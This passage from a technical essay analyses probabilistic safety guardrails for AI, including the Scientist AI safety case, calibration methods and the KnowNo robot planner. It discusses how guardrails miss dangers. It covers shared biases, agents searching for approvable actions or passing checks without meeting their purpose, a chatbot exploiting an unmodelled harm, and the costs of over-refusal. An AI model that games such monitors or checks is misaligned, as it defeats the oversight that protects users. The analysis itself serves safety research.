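The chatbot calculation gives a very different result if the errors share a cause. Suppose a Predictor has dropped the theory that growing emotional dependence on a chatbot harms people. It might then misjudge all 10,000 turns for that reason, even with no hidden goal. The table assumes that each cause is present in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, and that together the causes produce all 10,000 errors.

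| Number of separate causes | Share of Predictors that make every error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10^20,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10^200 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

The claim that a shared bias could make dangerous Predictors common is an inference from the safety case combined with research on approximate inference. The safety case reports no experiment that tests it. But some approximations lose whole theories, as mean-field inference does when theories form separate clusters. Separately trained networks can also share mistakes. In one ensemble, every reward model overrated answers formatted as lists.

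In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues themselves describe a bias that many queries would share. A system with limited computation will tend to underestimate how well a theory fits the data when the theory takes a lot of computation to apply, and so give it too little probability. Quantum physics applies to large molecules, for example, but the calculations are so hard that the system would give more weight to approximate theories from chemistry. That is sensible for predicting how molecules behave. But dangers that arise through long chains of events may also take a lot of computation to predict, and the system could then underestimate many of them at once.

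The same pressure could make the guardrail underestimate the chance that the agent it is checking has a secret plan. Bengio and colleagues expect this pressure to keep hidden agents out of Scientist AI's own theories, because ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less likely under the prior, and working out a secret plan would use computation that the system needs for other predictions. But a theory that the agent under review has a secret plan could also require a long description and a lot of computation, and sometimes it would be true.

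Dropping unlikely theories tends to lower risk estimates when the likely theories predict little harm. In the hospital example, dropping the alarm theory removes most of the estimated risk, while dropping the backup theory raises the estimate only from 1.9% to about 2.1%.

The researchers say their argument could fail if the loss has flat directions that matter for a harmful plan. A flat direction is a way of changing the Predictor that hardly affects its loss, so Predictors with similar losses can differ greatly along it. Suppose a Predictor's errors can vary in a million directions, 100 of which matter for a harmful plan, and the plan works if those 100 account for at least 0.1% of the total squared error. If all directions are equally likely, the 100 account for 0.01% on average, and a formula in the safety case puts the chance of their reaching 0.1% below one in 10^300. But if the loss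 penalized squared errors in those 100 directions 10,000 times less than in the others, they would account for about half of a typical Predictor's squared error, and nearly every Predictor at that level of loss would be dangerous.

Dropping unlikely theories could be such a direction, because it often increases the loss only slightly. Under the usual logarithmic loss, estimating a risk of 0.001 as 0.00001 adds about 0.004 nats on average. Estimating an even chance as 54% adds about the same amount, though that error would rarely change a guardrail's decision.

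Whether a Predictor counts as dangerous depends on the harm its use would cause, and the researchers say that ordinary approximation error could be the source of that harm. If many Predictors had the same bias, the theorem would still hold, but R would be large and the bound would guarantee little. In most cases, losing a theory would probably do no harm, because nothing would exploit the gap. But a chatbot trained to keep people talking could exploit a guardrail that no longer accounted for emotional dependence, even if nobody intended it to.

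### How well the safeguards deal with shared errors

The researchers expect the training loss to penalize dangerous errors. If it does, dangerous Predictors will be even rarer than in the calculation that treats all directions as equally likely. A theory also has to fit measurements, paraphrases and claims from many sources, so a Predictor that drops a true theory will often make worse predictions elsewhere. This should protect theories that explain a lot of existing data, but it gives less protection to a theory that matters only in situations that haven't happened yet, as in the earlier example of tampering with harm records.

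The safety case requires a loss that reaches zero only at the exact posterior. Practical losses may not meet this requirement, since a GFlowNet that never samples a particular theory can still have zero training loss.

The training objective must also give safety queries a minimum weight. Suppose these queries receive 10% of the weight and 1% of them concern servers that might carry alarms. Dropping the alarm theory would then add only about 0.00004 nats to the average logarithmic loss. Designers could raise the weight, but training also needs a good estimate of the right answer, and that estimate may omit the alarm theory if the Explainer never generates it.

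One design rule helps here by requiring the Explainer to consider whether any claim included in a query is true. If a technician's note said that the server carries alarms, the Explainer would have to consider that theory again. It would consider a danger that nobody has mentioned only if its own search found it.

Another reply is that a Predictor can start training with every probability near 50%. It would have to move far from that starting point to miss a danger, so its initial errors would be on the side of caution. This is true of a guardrail that compares the estimated risk with a fixed limit, because it would block anything with an estimated risk of 50%. But the guardrail in the safety case uses the difference between the estimated probability of harm if an answer is released and if it is withheld. If the Predictor estimates 50% in both cases, the difference is zero and the guardrail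 releases the answer.

The system can also abstain when it is unsure. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes building this into the guardrail by replacing the single estimate of harm with a range and comparing the top of the range with the limit, so that the system can deploy, abstain or defer. With a 1% limit, a range from 0.1% to 3% would stop the restart. But if every theory behind the range leaves out the alarms, its top can't exceed 0.2%, the highest risk under the remaining theories, and the range will give the system no reason to abstain. Abstaining is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and the researchers say cases where withholding an answer carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

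The researchers propose testing whether dangerous Predictors are rare by training many Predictors independently and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. A search that found none would not prove it, because a shared bias could make all the training runs drop the same theory, and the testers would notice only if they had thought of that theory themselves.

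## Corrections: wider posteriors, calibration on held-out data and safety margins

A safety margin like the one in the Scientist AI safety case makes the guardrail stricter without changing the posterior. Other corrections change how the system computes the posterior or adjust it afterward. Most of these work well when the approximation has found the right theories and only their spread or proportions are wrong, but they help much less when it has left a theory out.

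### Training estimators to be cautious

Balanced estimators add a penalty during training. Delaunoy describes them first for the classifier in neural ratio estimation. If d is again the probability it gives to a pair of parameters and data being genuine, the classifier is balanced when

average d over genuine pairs + average d over mismatched pairs = 1

Training adds λ × (sum − 1)² to the loss, with λ often set to 100. The exact classifier is balanced, so with enough simulations the penalty doesn't pull the network away from it.

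In the folder example, if the network gives the records theory a probability of 0.03 after a recent edit, when the exact value is 0.33, the sum is 0.976. The mistake itself raises the loss by 0.083, and the penalty adds another 0.056.

Delaunoy proves that a balanced classifier is less confident on average than the exact one, but this doesn't guarantee coverage. In tests on six problems with 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, balanced ratio estimation was conservative in every test, while the ordinary version was often overconfident when simulations were few. The balancing penalty needs almost no extra computation, but it makes posteriors less informative when simulations are scarce. On a particle-physics problem with 1,024 simulations, the estimator became conservative when the penalty's weight, λ, was about 25. When λ was about 1,000 or higher, the posterior began to collapse to the prior.

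The same penalty works for neural posterior estimation, where it gave conservative results on most of five problems. The exception was a problem whose posterior consists of two crescents, on which every method was overconfident with or without the penalty.

The penalty also barely changes when a network leaves out a rare theory. If one in 10,000 simulated servers carries alarms, leaving out this possibility changes the sum by at most 0.0001, which adds at most a millionth to the loss. Engineers could simulate such servers more often and correct for the altered prior afterward, but only if they had already thought of the alarm theory.

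Other training objectives penalize missing probability more directly. The forward KL does so in principle, and Delaunoy cites a method by Falkiewicz and colleagues that penalizes overconfidence itself. Delaunoy also suggests combining balanced estimators with ensembles, which raise coverage but require training several networks. Few people use these tools yet, and according to Delaunoy, most applied papers that report overconfidence don't change their algorithm to fix it.

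### Resampling the data

Variational inference can recover some of its lost uncertainty from the data. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, draw a random sample from the dataset with replacement, fit a mean-field approximation to it, repeat this many times and average the results. Each sample repeats some data points and omits others, so the centers of the approximations move about. With plenty of data and samples as large as the original dataset,

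bagged covariance = mean-field covariance + covariance of the estimate from one dataset to another

The second term contains the correlations that the mean-field approximation discards. In the example of two programs sharing a server's memory, suppose the agent's estimates come from many measurements. The mean-field variance of the total is 0.38 and the exact variance is 3.8, so the bagged variance is 4.18. Bagging raises the estimated crash risk from 0.06% to 16%, close to the exact 15%. If the correlation is −0.9 instead, the bagged estimate is 0.4%, which is far above the exact risk but still under the guardrail's 1% limit. The guardrail's decision is therefore correct in both cases.

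Bagging can also help when the model is wrong. In the weighing example, exact 95% intervals contained the true weight only 67% of the time when the model assumed half the real measurement error. Bagging would raise this to about 97%, because the second term reflects how much the readings really vary.

Fan and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the bagged credible regions contain the best-fitting parameters at least as often as they should, assuming the data point to a single best answer. They also suggest halving the bagged variances to remove the excess width, reasoning that both terms contribute equally to each variance, but that isn't true when correlations are strong. In the memory example, the bagged variance for each program is 1.19, and halving it would give about 0.6 instead of the correct 1.

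The researchers tested bagging on neural networks that assumed the wrong kind of noise. In six regression settings, nominal 95% prediction intervals contained between 92.9% and 93.8% of the outcomes without bagging, and between 94.6% and 95.7% with it. Both the errors and the corrections were modest, and the researchers measured them on the original data, not on unfamiliar inputs. Bagging requires one fit per sample. Five samples were often enough, though matching the exact posterior in a simple two-dimensional problem took about 30.

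Resampling can't add evidence that isn't in the dataset. If the approximation has dropped the alarm theory and nothing in the data favors it, the theory will probably be missing from every fit.

### Flattening the likelihood

The correction that Liu and Li propose in "Bend to Mend" weakens the evidence on purpose. They raise the likelihood to a power ω between 0 and 1, which usually widens the posterior, and then look for the ω that gives the right coverage:

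1. Split the data in half.
2. For each candidate ω, use the first half to estimate the quantity of interest. This estimate stands in for the unknown truth.
3. Draw many random samples from the second half and compute a 95% interval from each.
4. Choose the ω for which about 95% of the intervals contain the estimate from the first half.

Liu and Li prove that the coverage of the resulting interval approaches 95% as the data and the number of samples grow. They assume that the model is correct and that some ω gives the right coverage. In their simulations, the corrected intervals reached about 95% coverage, while ordinary variational intervals fell well short.

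The guarantee applies to one chosen quantity at a time. Liu and Li applied the method to 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which fall into a short group and a long group. The interval for the average length of the long eruptions didn't change, but the interval for the average wait after a short eruption widened from 53.5–55.9 minutes to 52.0–60.4 minutes. So a guardrail's designers would have to calibrate the quantity that determines harm.

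The method also requires many fits, about 10,000 for a grid of 100 values of ω with 100 samples each. Liu and Li report that variational inference takes 4.5 seconds on 3,000 data points. At that speed, the fits would take roughly 13 hours on one machine, although they can run in parallel.

A flatter likelihood can make a guardrail less cautious, because it moves the posterior towards the prior. Suppose a hospital server had a 0.1% prior probability of carrying alarms, and finding an unexpected cable raised this to 2%. With an ω of 0.5, the same cable would raise it only to about 0.45%. The average risk of a restart would then be about 0.5% instead of 1.9%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the restart. Balanced estimators can have the same effect, because they also pull the posterior towards the prior. Such a posterior can underestimate a danger that the evidence supports, even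 though statisticians call it conservative because it excludes few possibilities.

### Adjusting the posterior afterward

Temperature scaling takes almost no computation, but it divides all of a network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, so it can't correct every probability at once. The network in the hospital server example gave probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% for idle, backups and alarms, when the exact values were 90%, 8% and 2%. Even with unlimited held-out cases like this one, the best temperature is about 1.18, which raises the alarm probability only from 0.1% to 0.27% and the estimated risk from 0.2% to 0.36%. The guardrail therefore still allows the restart.

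A similar correction works for credible regions. If an inference method's 95% regions contain the truth too rarely, Delaunoy suggests using regions at a higher nominal level, chosen so that they contain the truth 95% of the time in tests.

More computation on the case at hand can also correct the estimate. Importance weighting takes a weighted average over draws from the approximate posterior, using the same weights that determine the effective sample size. This works best when the approximation is too wide. In the memory example, the forward-KL approximation put the crash risk at 8%. After weighting, 10,000 draws from it are about as informative as 1,900 draws from the exact posterior, which is enough to bring the estimate close to the correct 15%. Weighting draws from the narrower reverse-KL approximation is unreliable because the weights have infinite variance.

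Importance weighting can also correct a theory's probability when it is too low. If an amortized network gives the alarm theory 0.2% instead of 2%, the theory should appear about twice in 1,000 draws, each time with about ten times the usual weight, but there is a 14% chance that it never appears. With 10,000 draws that chance is negligible. If the network gives the theory a probability of zero, however, it will never appear, no matter how many draws are taken.

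A Markov chain can start from the network's draws and improve them step by step. It corrects the shape of a cluster of theories well, but it may take impractically long to cross to another cluster. Both methods require a likelihood that the system can compute and give up some of the speed that made amortized inference attractive.

### Conformal prediction and a robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction leaves the model's probabilities as they are and uses labeled cases to decide how many answers to keep. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to KnowNo, a robot planner based on a language model. For example, someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model lists four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of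 the five a probability.

To calibrate the system, the researchers collected 400 scenarios and labeled the right option in each. A scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. For a success rate of 85%, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st (0.85 × 401, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2 from then on. It carries out the option if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several. With probabilities of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it would ask.

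The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new scenario and the 400 old ones are equally likely to have come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The robot keeps the right option if the new score is among the lowest 341, which has a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues also make the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

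For tasks with several steps, the researchers score the whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the complete task. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler method that uses the model's probabilities as they are, adding options from most to least likely until their total probability passes a set level. The researchers tuned that level so that both methods would plan correctly equally often.

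| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | never |
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | never |

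In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than the target because the guarantee covers only the plan, and the robot may still fail to carry it out. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased towards certain answer letters, calibration still kept the plans on target, but the robot would have asked for help more often, 86% of the time. Labeling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

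The researchers also tried estimating the probabilities from 20 differently worded prompts. In some scenarios, none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so it got a probability of zero. Beyond a certain point, asking for more help no longer improved the success rate. KnowNo's fifth option partly addresses this problem by letting the model give some probability to a step it hasn't listed. A guardrail could include a similar option for unknown theories, but calibrating it would require cases in which all the listed theories were wrong.

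Conformal risk control extends the idea to the average size of a loss. Suppose the loss is 1 when a guardrail allows a harmful action and 0 when it blocks one. With n harmful actions for calibration, the designers choose the loosest threshold for which

(number of harmful actions allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ acceptable miss rate

With 999 such actions and an acceptable rate of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine. With 99 actions it must block them all, and with fewer than 99 only a threshold that blocks every possible action can provide the guarantee.

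### Rare harms, new conditions and an agent that searches

Conformal guarantees are averages over all cases, so a system can meet them and still fail on rare, dangerous ones. If 1% of kitchen tasks involve something dangerous, a robot could get all of them wrong and still meet its 85% target. Raising the target to 99.99% would require at least 9,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. Calibrating on harmful cases alone solves the averaging problem, but people must first find and label enough of them.

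New conditions break exchangeability. Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of familiar dangers and 41% of unfamiliar ones, and a tenth of the dangers in the calibration set are unfamiliar. It misses 5% of the dangers in that set. In a hospital where half of the dangers are unfamiliar, the same guardrail would miss 21%. Temperature scaling has the same weakness, as Ovadia and colleagues found when they distorted their test images.

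An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve also breaks exchangeability, because it doesn't propose actions at random. Even with a calibrated miss rate of 1%, the chance of at least one mistaken approval can then reach the 63% calculated earlier for 100 independent proposals. Designers can recalibrate on the agent's own proposals, but the new calibration will be out of date once further training changes them.

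### Stricter triggers

The simplest way to correct the trigger is to lower its threshold. If designers know that the guardrail never understates a risk by more than a factor of ten, a threshold of 0.1% keeps the exact risk at or below 1%. But a lower threshold can't separate cases to which the guardrail assigns the same risk. In the earlier example of two hospital servers, the guardrail gave both the same low risk, which was right only for server A. Any threshold low enough to block server B also blocks server A. Every correction that uses only the guardrail's output has this limitation, including temperature scaling and conformal calibration.

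A worst-case guardrail can do better because its guarantee covers every action, including those an agent finds by searching, and doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones. But the guarantee holds only if the true theory keeps enough probability to stay in the set of theories the guardrail considers.

The strictest trigger refuses by default and allows an action only after specific checks. A hospital could require someone to trace the cables before any restart. This would protect server B even if the guardrail's posterior had dropped the alarm theory, because the rule doesn't depend on it. The rule protects only against dangers that the checks can reveal, and it is safe only where waiting does no harm. An agent may also look for ways to pass the checks without meeting their purpose.

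### The cost of too much caution

Wider posteriors and stricter triggers make a system refuse and ask questions more often. In the food-sorting test, KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. When Ren and colleagues ran the simpler method untuned, at the same nominal error level as KnowNo, the robot asked for help at 87% of steps.

If harmful actions are rare, most refusals will be false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and a guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. Users will see about 200 mistaken refusals for every harmful action, and they may start to override the guardrail without looking or switch it off. If a third of users disable a guardrail that catches 99% of harmful actions, it prevents only 66% of them, assuming those actions are spread evenly among users. A guardrail that catches 90% would prevent more if everyone kept it on.

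Asking people too many questions can also make their answers worse. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always choose correctly when asked. If they chose wrongly 10% of the time and the robot asked about 67% of tasks, the success rate could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. In the off-switch game, deferring has no benefit if the human approves every plan without reading it.

Designers can reduce the number of refusals by asking for information that settles the question. For example, tracing a server's cables once can prevent many later refusals, but asking someone to approve each restart may only replace the guardrail's guess with a tired person's guess.

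| Remedy | Error it can correct | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced estimators | Posteriors too narrow after few simulations | A computable posterior density; simulations that include the danger |
| Ensembles | Mistakes that differ between training runs | Members that don't share the mistake |
| Variational bagging | Lost correlations and some effects of a wrong model | Plenty of data that point to one best answer |
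| Flattened likelihood | Intervals too narrow for one chosen quantity | A correct model and enough data to split |
| Temperature scaling | Confidence that is generally too high or too low | Held-out cases like future ones |
| Importance weighting, Markov chains | Wrong proportions among theories already found | A computable likelihood and a good starting approximation |
| Conformal prediction and risk control | Miscalibration, on average over cases | Exchangeable, labeled cases |
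| Lower threshold | Risks understated by up to a known factor | A reliable limit on that factor |
| Worst-case set of theories | Dangerous theories with too little probability | A true theory that keeps enough probability to stay in the set |
| Refusal by default | Missing theories about dangers that the checks can reveal | Safe inaction and people willing to do the checks |
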